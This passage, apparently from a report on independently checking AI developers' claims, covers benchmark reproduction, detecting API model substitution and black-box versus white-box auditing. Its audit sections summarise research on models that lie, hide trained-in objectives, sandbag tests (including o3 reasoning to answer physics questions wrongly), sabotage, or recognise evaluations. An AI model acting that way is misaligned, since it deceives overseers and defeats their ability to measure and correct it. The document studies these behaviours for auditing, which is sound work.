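This was close to the three-question test in practice, and OpenAI failed it mainly because it cited laws without identifying anyone the release would hurt. But the case was unusually favourable to disclosure. US courts presume that their own records are open, and that presumption doesn't cover logs on a company's servers. The user was also dead, and her conversations were the main evidence. The ruling gives little reason to expect that a court would unseal the chats of a living user who objected.

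## Repeating a published test without the raw outputs

An outsider who has a benchmark's questions and can query the model can run the developer's test again, even if the developer never releases its own outputs. The procedure is:

1. Fix the model version, the settings, the prompts and the scorer (the program or person that marks the answers).
2. Run the test, preferably more than once.
3. Compare the result with the published one.
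4. Explain any gap.

Withholding the raw outputs matters most when a repeated test gives a different score from the published one and someone tries to explain why. The cause could be the model, the prompts, the scorer or chance, and nobody can tell which from the two overall scores.

### Fixing the conditions

A product name can refer to different models at different times. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) warn in *Model Equality Testing* that a service can change without notice when its provider retrains the model or updates the software that runs it. Some developers offer dated versions meant to stay the same, and a tester should use the one named in the system card. But companies retire old versions, and then nobody outside the company can run the test again. If the developer has released the raw outputs, people can still re-score them years later.

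Sometimes outsiders never had the version that was tested. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, archived copies of its announcement first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% about three hours later. Four other figures also changed, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI多次修改GPT-6 Astra基准测试数据，部分成绩一度大幅变化* (2026), relaying Fortune's reporting. OpenAI said most results vary by a few points with the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), the test software and the run, and that it had corrected the figures to give its best estimate of the performance users would get. That's plausible, but a reader with only the two percentages can't tell which of these causes lowered the rate.

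The settings include the harness, the software around a model that controls its tools and what it remembers between requests. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, ran Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% with OpenAI's own. Even with reasoning switched off, it scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness. An outsider who had read only the higher figure and repeated the test with the standard harness would have scored 37 points lower and might have accused OpenAI of making the number up. ARC Prize had published both scores, so readers could see that the harness accounted for the gap.

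For the same reason, a tester needs the exact wording of the prompts, any worked examples, the number of attempts allowed and what the model could look up. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives this kind of detail for a test in which models fix real software bugs. Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human fix. If a developer left that history in place without mentioning it, a careful repeat without it would probably give a lower score, and the tester couldn't find out why by rerunning the test. Incomplete protocols were one of the main problems Chaudhury found in the study where readers could verify only 21% of claims.

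Random variation remains even when everything else matches, because the software usually picks each token partly by chance. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). A developer that ran a test five times might publish the average or the best run, and anyone repeating the test should do the same. If a system card gives only one percentage, readers may not be able to tell which it is.

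Scoring can be wrong too, because of a software bug or a wrong answer key. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, list a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, that led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), two researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder compared 12 models' answers to 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and found 63 wrong keys among 69 disputed questions. Those 63 are only about 1.2% of the questions compared, but they can matter when two models' scores are a point apart.

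An outsider who has the developer's raw outputs can run a second scorer on the same answers, so any change in the score must come from the scoring. If the outputs are withheld, the outsider has to generate new answers, and a change in the score could come from the scorer or from anything else that differs between the runs.

### When the reasoning is only a summary

Many models now write out long reasoning before they answer, and companies often show users only a summary of it. One motive is to protect trade secrets, rather than privacy, by stopping competitors from training on the full text.

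A tester may need only the final answers to calculate a score, but they aren't enough to interpret it. Kirgis and colleagues note that an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly produces the same result as one that never considers it. They also cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer some physics questions wrongly because doing too well would bring a penalty. Scores don't distinguish deliberate failure from inability, and a summary a few lines long could easily leave out the one sentence that shows the difference.

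Hidden reasoning can also make a result harder to repeat. OpenAI's harness for ARC-AGI-3 compressed long conversations and preserved Astra's reasoning between requests in a form that outsiders can't read. The standard harness let the model choose which notes to carry forward. Preserving the reasoning probably explains part of the 37-point gap between the two harnesses' scores, but ARC Prize changed both features together, so the scores don't show how much. A tester who wants to match the higher score has to use the developer's software and trust what it does.

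*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes using the summaries as evidence of which model is running. This suits most outsiders, who see a fixed interface and control neither the sampling nor the logging. But if another program writes the summaries, a company could change either the program or the model without changing the other. For checking a particular score, it would be more useful for the developer to show an auditor the full reasoning for a random sample of questions.

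### A 20-question gap

Suppose a developer reports 400 correct answers out of 500 (80%), and an outsider who repeats the test with the same questions gets 380 (76%). Could chance alone explain the gap of 4 percentage points?

With only the totals, the outsider has to treat the runs as two separate samples:

- Together, the runs have 780 correct answers out of 1,000, or 0.78.
- The standard error of the gap, which is roughly how much it would vary by chance, is √(0.78 × 0.22 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.026.
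- Dividing the gap by its standard error gives z = 0.04 / 0.026 ≈ 1.5.

By this calculation, a gap at least this large would appear about 13% of the time even if nothing had changed between the runs, so chance could explain it.

Now suppose the developer releases its item-level results, and the outsider can match them question by question:

| | Correct in the repeat | Wrong in the repeat |
|---|---|---|
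| Correct in the developer's run | 375 | 25 |
| Wrong in the developer's run | 5 | 95 |

The totals are still 400 and 380, but 470 questions came out the same both times and give no evidence about a change. The paired test, known as McNemar's test, uses only the other 30. If the runs differed only by luck, each of these questions would be as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so the split would be about 15 to 15. The actual split is 25 to 5, so z = (25 − 5) / √30 ≈ 3.7. Luck would produce a split this uneven only about once in 3,000 tries.

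The first calculation is so much weaker because it allows for one run having harder questions, although both runs had the same ones. The outsider also cannot work out the paired result from the totals. If the repeat had lost 120 questions and gained 100, the totals would again be 400 and 380, but the paired z would be only 1.3.

A z of 1.5 doesn't show that the runs agree. The 95% interval for the gap is about −1 to 9 points, so the model in the repeat could be much worse than the one in the developer's test. The paired interval, about 2 to 6 points, makes chance an unlikely explanation for the gap, but it doesn't identify the cause or show which run was the better measurement.

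To find the cause, someone has to read the 25 lost answers. If they stop in mid-sentence, the repeat probably had a lower length limit. If they are right but in an unexpected format, the scorer caused the loss. The split could also be uneven, without any change to the model, if the developer ran the test ten times and published its best run. Also, z is calculated as if the questions were independent. If the 25 lost questions were all about the same five reading passages, they would amount to about five independent changes, and z would be too high.

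An outsider without the item-level results can still improve on the first calculation by running the test ten times. Suppose the totals all fall between 374 and 386. A reported 400 would then look too high to be ordinary variation between runs. Either the conditions were different or the developer published an unusually good run. The outsider still wouldn't know which questions to examine to find the cause.

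### Is the service running the model it names?

A repeat can also fail because the service is running an altered or different model from the one in the published test. Companies often sell access to a model through an API, an interface that lets other software send it prompts. A provider can save money by quantizing the model, which means storing its weights less precisely, or by swapping in a smaller one. Without cryptographic proof, which needs the provider's cooperation, outsiders have to judge from the outputs whether the model is the same.

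Gao and colleagues developed a way to test whether an API is running a particular model using only its text replies. It works best for open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, because the tester can run the published weights as a reference. The tester sends the same prompts to the reference and the API, ten times each, and compares the replies position by position. If both are running the same model, a reply from the API should match one from the reference about as often as two replies from the same source match each other.

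For example, suppose the reference continues a sentence with "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the API continues it with "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". Within each pair, two of the three words match. When each reference reply is compared with each API reply, an average of half a word matches. The distance is the sum of the two within-pair averages minus twice the average across the pairs, or 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. If the sources were the same, the distance would be close to zero. The tester then shuffles the replies between the two sources many times and recalculates the distance each time. If shuffling rarely produces a distance as large as the original, the sources probably differ. Four replies are too few to show anything, so the real test uses hundreds.

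In simulations using ten replies per prompt, this test detected a range of changes with a median success rate of 77.4%. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 services from nine providers offering four Llama models. Eleven gave outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The team disclosed this in the paper and released its code and data so that others can check the work.

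A test can fail even if the provider hasn't swapped the model. Perplexity's services failed every time, but their replies were also less varied than the reference's, which could come from a different setting. A pass is also fairly weak evidence that the model is unchanged, because the test sometimes misses real changes. It had 75% power to tell Llama 3.1's 8-billion-parameter model from its 70-billion-parameter one.

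Outsiders don't have a closed model's weights to use as a reference, but they can compare the API's current replies with its earlier ones. A tester who saves a few hundred replies on launch day can check months later whether the service has changed. This comparison doesn't show whether the launch version was the one described in the system card.

The evidence of outright substitution is stronger for resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models like GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the official service isn't available. The addresses of these services appeared in the code of 187 research papers. The team tested eight models through each of three services and compared the replies with known fingerprints (patterns typical of particular models). Of the 24 combinations, 11 failed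 this check and three more differed greatly from the official version. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through the resellers.

Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint matching another model supports the idea of a swap but doesn't prove it, and that a pass applies only to the period of the test. Their results come from three unofficial resellers and aren't evidence that OpenAI or Google swap models on their own customers. Anyone repeating a developer's test should use the official API, because otherwise they may blame the developer for a reseller's substitution.

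Later tests are designed to avoid false accusations. Providers often add their own system prompts, and *AgentProv* (2026) finds that these can cause a text-based test to wrongly flag an honest provider. Its own test instead looks at which tools a model calls in set situations, and it detected the difference in all 630 pairs of models evaluated. That is good evidence that the test catches swaps, but the rate of false alarms is what matters to an honest provider.

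Providers can also try to avoid detection by quantizing the model, substituting another at random for some requests, or treating benchmark questions differently, according to work cited in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). *API-TAIL* (2026) tests for random substitution by measuring how surprising each reply would be if the named model had written it. A swap leaves some individual replies that don't fit, whereas an honest change of settings shifts all the replies together. Other tests that allowed for the same honest settings had no statistical power to detect a 10% substitution rate from 200 requests. But *API-TAIL* requires the tester to score text with the named model, which for a closed model usually means asking the company under suspicion.

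### The dispute over Google's breast-cancer system

Researchers were arguing about withheld records well before ChatGPT. In January 2020, McKinney and colleagues at Google Health and partner institutions published *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* in Nature. Their system predicted breast cancer from mammograms better than human experts. It reduced false positives by 5.7 percentage points in a US dataset and 1.2 points in a British one, and false negatives by 9.4 and 2.7 points. The British data came from almost 26,000 women at three NHS hospital groups, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Large Google Health study gives boost to breast AI*. Google didn't release the code or the trained model and couldn't share the American data.

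That October, Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues objected in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (2020) that nobody could reproduce the work. Google's paper left out basic training settings, including the learning rate for two of the system's three networks. Google's researchers had said that their code depended too heavily on internal tools to release. The critics replied that Google could still publish the code with documentation, or show how it worked on small artificial examples. They accepted that privacy law restricts sharing patients' data, but said this did not excuse withholding code. If the images had to stay private, they said, Google should release the system's predictions and the correct labels, or at least let some independent investigators verify the analysis.

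In a reply published alongside the criticism, McKinney and colleagues added the missing settings. They pointed out that any researcher could apply for access to the British images, and that another group had already published results using them. The American images belonged to a hospital system, which had approved sharing them only with a trusted party. According to the reply, much of the code was already public and the rest was of little use outside Google. McKinney and colleagues argued that releasing the model could lead people to use an unapproved medical device and might expose information about the patients in its training data. They also gave a commercial reason, that medical technology has to remain a sustainable business.

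The reply makes a good case for keeping the American images private, but it never directly answers the request for predictions and labels. It offers only a general statement about being cautious with anything derived from patients' data. A table with the system's score, the radiologist's decision and the eventual diagnosis for each case would have needed no images, names or dates, and would have carried much less risk than the mammograms. Anyone could have used it to recalculate the published figures and run a paired test, since the radiologists and the system had judged the same cases. To check whether the diagnoses were right and the researchers had chosen the cases fairly, the critics' independent investigators would still have needed access to the underlying data.

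Google later tested version 1.2 of the system on mammograms from 115,973 women at five British screening services. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system caught 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and correctly cleared 94.3% of women without cancer, compared with 95.2% for the reader. The team compared the paired readings using a version of McNemar's test. Google employees were among the researchers, and the system had changed since 2020, so the study supports the general claim but doesn't reproduce the original figures.

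The team also ran the system at 12 working screening sites, where its results didn't affect patients' care. At first it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%, so the researchers had to raise its threshold. Nobody could have found this problem by rechecking the 2020 predictions, even with a complete release.

### An error that the outputs exposed

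The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) ranks AI agents and releases full records of what they did. In one of its tests, an agent must change flight bookings for a simulated customer. HAL ran nine models with two kinds of surrounding software, one designed for this test and one for general use. On the 41 of 50 tasks that involve the booking database, the general-purpose version scored 13 points lower, so general-purpose software appeared to reduce performance substantially.

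Without running an agent or a model, Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that most of the gap between the specialised agent and the general agent came from the scorer. The scorer ran only when a conversation formally ended. The general agent often sent a closing message and stopped, which didn't count as an ending, so the conversation went unmarked and the software recorded it as a failure. The scorer had marked 98% of the specialised agent's conversations but only 51% of the general agent's. When Liu marked the rest under the same rule, the general agent's score rose from 0.30 to 0.43 and the two agents tied overall.

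Most of that rise comes from tasks where the agent only had to look something up, which an agent that did nothing could also pass. The specialised agent was scored by the same rule, so the comparison is fair. The clearest evidence comes from 23 unmarked conversations where the task required a change to a booking. In each, the agent made the required change, but the leaderboard counted it as a failure.

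Rerunning the test with the same software would have reproduced the wrong score, so the repeat would have looked successful. Liu needed the saved conversations to find the error. HAL's own team had used its logs in a similar way a year earlier. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes how the team finished evaluating another agent and then discovered that the agent's built-in examples included real test questions.

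Liu reported the scoring error on 3 September 2026. Within five weeks, HAL's team had confirmed it and added a note that the general agent's scores were a lower bound, but did not change the scores.

Liu also found that re-scoring saved outputs can introduce new errors. For a related benchmark, the scoring software misread four files and rebuilt the test without some of the tools it needed. The scores for those files fell by 59 to 82 points, but the software still printed a result. A similar file that it read correctly kept its original score. It is safer to test the scoring software first on a similar file whose correct score is already known.

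## Auditing a model's behaviour without seeing inside it

Liu found the leaderboard's scoring error in saved conversations, without access to any model's weights or activations. Outsiders can check many claims about behaviour this way, using only a model's answers. They are much better placed to check a company's claim that its lending model treats men and women alike than a claim that its chatbot rarely lies or has no hidden goals.

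### The case for looking inside

In early 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading closed models worked almost entirely with black-box access. When Google lobbied the EU over the AI Act in 2021, it said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* called this claim unsubstantiated and argued the opposite.

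An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of a model's possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter, so a failure that only a rare phrase triggers will probably go unnoticed. The auditor also can't test a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test cases can correct the model's behaviour on them without fixing the underlying flaw.

An auditor with white-box access can also calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output, and use them to search for inputs that make the model fail. Fine-tuning the model (training it a little further) can show whether it has a dangerous ability that ordinary prompts don't bring out.

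This is a convincing argument that more access permits more kinds of test, but a regulator can't tell from it how much better the resulting audit would be. The size of the improvement matters because access can put trade secrets and users' privacy at risk.

### Measuring what access is worth

Goyal, Cen and Ho tried to put numbers on this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, published in November 2026. They had a probe, in this case a small neural network, stand in for the auditor:

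1. Choose an audit question and collect examples where the right answer is known.
2. Give the probe some information from the model, such as its replies to 50 queries, and train the probe to produce the right answer.
3. Test the probe on examples it has not seen.
4. Repeat with more or less access to the model, more or fewer queries, and a larger or smaller probe, which represents the auditor's computing power.

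At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. Next it received the score or probabilities behind the answer, and then the hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. For each new level, the researchers added a block to the probe and froze its existing blocks, so it could build on what it had learned with less access.

| Audit question | Models audited | Queries | Parameters in the probe |
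|---|---|---|---|
| How differently does a classifier treat two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Did the developer report the model's real response to a query? | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Is a chatbot's reply a lie? | Four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 conversations per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

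Each combination was run 64 times with different random choices. Some of the charts show the best run as scored on the test data, which makes the probes look rather better than an auditor should expect. The differences between levels of access are more informative than the scores.

### Fairness is mostly a matter of asking enough questions

The fairness task used the demographic parity gap, the difference between the shares of two groups that receive a positive decision. If a lending model approves 60% of men and 50% of women, the gap is 0.10. To produce classifiers with a wide range of gaps, the team rewarded or penalised the gap during training. They measured each classifier's true gap on 10,000 separate cases.

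Extra access to the model cut the average error of the estimate by only 0.01 to 0.03. Extra queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10.

The gap in approval rates between men and women is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from outputs alone, and the remaining problem is chance. If an auditor submits applications from 50 men and 50 women to a model that approves about half of each, the standard error is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.10, and a real gap of 0.10 could easily come out as zero. With 5,000 of each, the standard error falls to 0.01. Someone auditing a lending model should generally seek a higher query limit before arguing for access to activations.

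### When the developer chooses the answers

That advice assumes that the answers come from the model used on real applicants. A company usually knows when a regulator is auditing it, and it can change some of the answers without changing the model.

A bank can pass a fairness audit by falsifying only a few of its model's answers. Suppose an auditor submits applications from 200 men and 200 women, and the legal limit for the gap between their approval rates is 0.05. The model approves 120 men and 100 women, a gap of 0.10. If the bank reports approvals for ten more women, the gap becomes 0.05 and the bank passes, while its real customers get the same decisions as before. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, prove that the bank has to change at least as many answers as the excess gap multiplied by the size of the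 smaller group. In their own example, two changed answers out of 400 hide an excess of 0.01. The ten changes in the bank's case are more worrying, because an audit with 400 queries can't measure a gap to within 0.01 even if everyone is honest.

Something similar may already have happened outside AI audits. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta monitored the keywords Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements in its public ad library. Meta then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what it found. The regulators saw fewer scams, though Meta had not adopted systematic filtering.

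In the second task, Goyal, Cen and Ho simulated a developer who alters answers by reporting the model's response to a different input, chosen to be similar to the real one but to get the opposite decision. When the probe was given only the reported decisions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, which is chance, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Averaged over all amounts of data and probe sizes, the AUROC rose by 0.08 when the probe was also given the score behind the decision, and by another 0.06 with the last hidden layer. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer added 0.05, plausibly because it is closest to the input and keeps details that later layers discard.

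Those gains bring the average to only about 0.69, and the experiment made the auditor's task easier in two ways. The probe was trained on roughly 1,050 classifiers of the same design, with every honest and altered response labelled, which no real auditor has. The simulated developer also handed over genuine activations from the wrong input instead of inventing them. Goyal, Cen and Ho argue that inventing several consistent layers would be harder than changing one answer, which is probably right, but they didn't test it.

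An auditor who can't see inside the model can also get some of the answers from a second source. For example, the auditor could submit some of the same applications through the bank's public website and compare the decisions. If the bank has changed ten of 400 answers and can't tell which ones the auditor will check, 20 checks have a 40% chance of exposing at least one change (1 − 0.975²⁰), and 100 checks have a 92% chance.

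Godinot and colleagues propose making manipulation harder by hiding from the bank which answers count. The regulator requires decisions on, say, 4,000 applicants, then retrieves 400 of them using a cryptographic method that conceals its selection. The bank would have to change about 100 answers to bring the gap down to 0.05 across all 4,000. It would need considerably more changes to be confident of passing, because the gap among the hidden 400 will differ by chance from the gap among the rest, and each additional change makes it more likely that a check will expose one.

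*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists other ways to cheat, such as presenting a biased sample as evidence or giving fair-sounding explanations for unfair decisions. It also considers a company that works through a dishonest auditor. A company can also behave honestly during the audit and change its model afterwards. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) concludes that only continuing audits can deal with that.

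### Detecting lies

A false reply can have the same wording whether it is a lie or an honest mistake. One would expect internal representations to help most in telling the two apart.

For the third task, Goyal, Cen and Ho used conversations from the public dataset Liars' Bench. In each one, a user asks whether a statement is true, and the system prompt instructs the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. A reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

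With 3,000 conversations and no access to the model's hidden layers, the probe reached an average AUROC of 0.90, meaning it scored a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply 90% of the time. With only 100 conversations but access to the hidden layer nearest the output, it reached 0.92, so access to that layer helped slightly more than thirty times as much data. With both the layer and 3,000 conversations, it reached 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

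If these figures hold elsewhere, an auditor looking for lies could ask for only one layer's activations. This would be much easier for a company to accept than full white-box access.

The averages combine very different results for individual models. From the reply text alone, the AUROC was 0.91 for Google's Gemma but 0.78 for Mistral's model. Mistral's model was also the exception to the pattern, because the probe kept improving with deeper layers and more data could replace missing layers. An access rule based on Gemma's results would give an auditor of Mistral's model too little access.

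More seriously, the same probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. In one, a model denies knowing something when the user admits to a harmful purpose. In another, it picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on new kinds. On the changed-answer lies, it was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral's model, no better than chance.

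More evidence sometimes made the probe worse at detecting lies. When it had access to hidden layers, extra conversations slightly lowered its average score on new lies. On the changed-answer lies, a few numbers summarising the log-probabilities worked better than the layers did. The probe had probably learned, in part, to recognise a model following an instruction to deceive rather than to recognise a lie.

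When a company says its probes found no deception, an AUROC of 0.99 is weak support for that claim unless the company also reports how the probes performed on lies unlike those in their training set. Even an auditor with white-box access needs known examples of several kinds of lie to test this, and nobody has a good supply of examples in which a frontier model lied without being instructed or trained to.

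### The search for a hidden objective

A hidden objective is even harder to find, because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere tested whether auditors could find one. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Such a model might recommend films unprompted because it had learned that replies with film recommendations scored higher. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

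*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal, Cen and Ho add that the team with only API access did not find it, while a team with the weights and the training data did. This suggests that auditors need white-box access but doesn't prove it, because only one team worked without it. The comparison also mixes two kinds of access, since searching the training data doesn't involve looking inside the model.

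Later work suggests that both kinds helped. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), AI agents played the same game using chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents did so in 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search mattered most for success. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so they may succeed less often on an unfamiliar model.

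Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 so that anyone could study it. Two black-box techniques that had sometimes worked on the original revealed almost nothing when used on the copy. One makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The other has it continue a text about an assistant that behaves oddly, which had revealed something relevant in 11.4% of samples from the original. The team found a pattern in the activations that appeared when the model was exploiting a flaw, but didn't test whether an auditor could have used it to find the objective.

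AuditBench complicates the result much more. It consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made up to ten guesses per attempt. It identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The three best tools were all black-box and succeeded 52% to 58% of the time. In each, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts and the investigator read all the results.

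Tools for examining the model's internals helped on the easiest targets, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly against confessing, they lowered the rate by three to four points. None of these tools helped to find one hidden behaviour, which was giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. But when the investigator had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

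Internal tools can still be useful. Some turned up relevant evidence that the investigator didn't know how to use, and a more capable investigator might do better. The most successful black-box tools also need more access than a customer's chat window provides. The investigator could force the model to begin its reply with chosen words, or feed it raw text without the usual chat format. A company that offers "black-box access" through its public app may be withholding the most useful kind.

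In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured how much seeing a model's internals helps an auditor, separately from how much asking good questions helps. They trained 720 copies of a small model to use a hidden rule to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. Some copies learned to explain their rule truthfully, others learned to give a false explanation, and the rest were not trained to explain it at all. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

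When the explanations were truthful, asking for them worked best, with 81.8% of predictions correct compared with 79.4% for the best internal tool. Without explanations, the auditor predicted 75.0% correctly from the ten decisions alone. Adding the best internal tool, which uses gradients to estimate how much each fact contributed to a decision, raised this to 79.7%. When the explanations were false, asking for them made the auditor's predictions slightly less accurate than not asking.

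Most other internal tools, including several popular ones, added about one point or nothing. But the best tool's lead grew to about ten points when the auditor saw only three decisions instead of ten. Access to the model's internals helped most when data was scarce, as it did in lie detection.

### Concealed abilities and overt sabotage

A company may claim that its model lacks an ability, for example that it is too weak at biology to help anyone make a weapon. The claim fails if the model underperformed on the test, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team at the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, some of which hid an ability, and a second team had to say which. The second team classified one of the five correctly using black-box methods and probes, and two once it could also train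 the models.

Training on a single correct example from the test brought out the full ability of every model that had been sandbagging. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. This hardly matters when checking a claim about what a model can't do, because the auditor can fine-tune the model on an example or two and report the higher score without deciding why the first was low. The auditor needs permission to train the model, for which de facto white-box access is enough. The models in this game followed a simple trained-in rule for when to underperform, and the method might work less well on a model that sandbags without being trained to.

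Audits do better when the model isn't hiding anything. In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues' *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), a person working with an AI agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it, and cleared two harmless ones. This offers some reassurance that audits can catch crude sabotage, but little evidence that they can catch subtle sabotage.

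Models may also behave well because they recognise a test. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that a lack of observed failures is then no longer strong evidence of safety. It suggests training a probe to check whether a model's activations distinguish tests from ordinary use. If they do, the model could be adjusting its behaviour during tests, though the difference might not affect what it does. A probe might also miss a difference that another probe would find.

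### Choosing access by the question

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) mostly match the level of access to the stakes. They suggest that black-box access may suit a minor update or a low-risk model, grey-box access a significant jump in ability, and white-box access a step change or a case where the decision to release depends on the audit. This is sensible for a regulator setting general rules, but for someone checking a particular claim, the content of the claim is a better guide to the access needed.

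An auditor can in principle check a claim about a model from its answers alone if the claim depends only on those answers. Any two models that answered every possible query identically would then both satisfy the claim or both fail it. A fairness gap meets this condition, and a modest number of queries will measure it. Black-box access is therefore enough to check a claim about a fairness gap, provided the auditor can confirm some of the answers through a channel the developer doesn't control.

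A hidden objective that affects behaviour also meets the condition, because some query would reveal it, but that query can be hard to find. An auditor should start with a large and varied set of prompts, including raw text and forced openings, since these did best in AuditBench. Training data and activations then help mainly by suggesting where to look. To test for a concealed ability, the auditor should ask for permission to fine-tune the model.

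An auditor can't tell from a model's answers alone whether it is lying, because the same false answer could be a mistake or a lie. The auditor should therefore ask for activations from at least one layer near the output, and for examples of several kinds of lie to test a lie-detection probe on.

Choosing the right technique matters as much as the level of access. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists what each method requires: adversarial questioning needs only queries, many interpretability methods need the activations of particular layers, and using gradients to look for hidden triggers needs somewhat more. An auditor who asks for "white-box access" without naming a method may win a major concession from the developer without being able to do a better audit.

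Auditors can also find out what their methods miss by having a colleague plant flaws in models, then searching for them blind. If an auditor can't find the planted flaws, its failure to find any in a company's model is very weak evidence that the model has none. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) uses this method on medical prediction models, with GPT-6 Astra as the auditor. Astra can only query the models, and the researchers record every query and read any in which it tried to look inside them.

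None of these results comes from auditing a closed frontier model for a problem it developed on its own. The fairness and substitution experiments used classifiers with five inputs and three hidden layers, far simpler than any language model. The lie-detection results come from four open-weight models and one main kind of lie. In AuditBench and Pando, researchers deliberately instilled the behaviour through narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than a flaw that emerges gradually. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results from such models vary with the training method and may not carry over to natural behaviour. The broad lesson about fairness probably carries over to frontier models, because it follows from what a fairness gap is, but the finding that one layer is enough to catch lies is much less secure.

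Outsiders can't repeat these comparisons on a closed model, because measuring the value of each level of access requires having all of them. A developer that refuses access on the grounds that it would add little could run them on its own model and publish the curves.

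## Checking statistics about users when the logs stay private

Only a chatbot's interaction logs show how many people discuss their health with it, and the company that runs it keeps those logs private. The company instead publishes usage reports, which give percentages for who uses the product and what they use it for. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, on these reports: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." An outsider can still work out how far a percentage might be wrong and what small release of information would help to check it.

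### How a company turns conversations into percentages

The company draws a random sample of conversations and removes those it won't analyse, such as children's. An AI model reads each remaining conversation and either picks a label from a list or writes a short description. Software groups similar conversations, drops any group with too few people and counts the conversations in the rest. The conversation with the tenant who asked about her deposit would be one of a million, counted in the share for practical advice.

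*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's best-known report of this kind. Six of its seven authors list OpenAI as an affiliation. Anthropic's equivalent is the Economic Index, a series of reports on Claude. The table's comparison of the companies' labelling methods comes from *Where can AI be used?* (2026), its sample details from The Decoder, and its description of OpenAI's privacy rule from United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. O*NET is the US government's database of occupations and the tasks they involve.

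| Step | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic's Economic Index, August 2025 |
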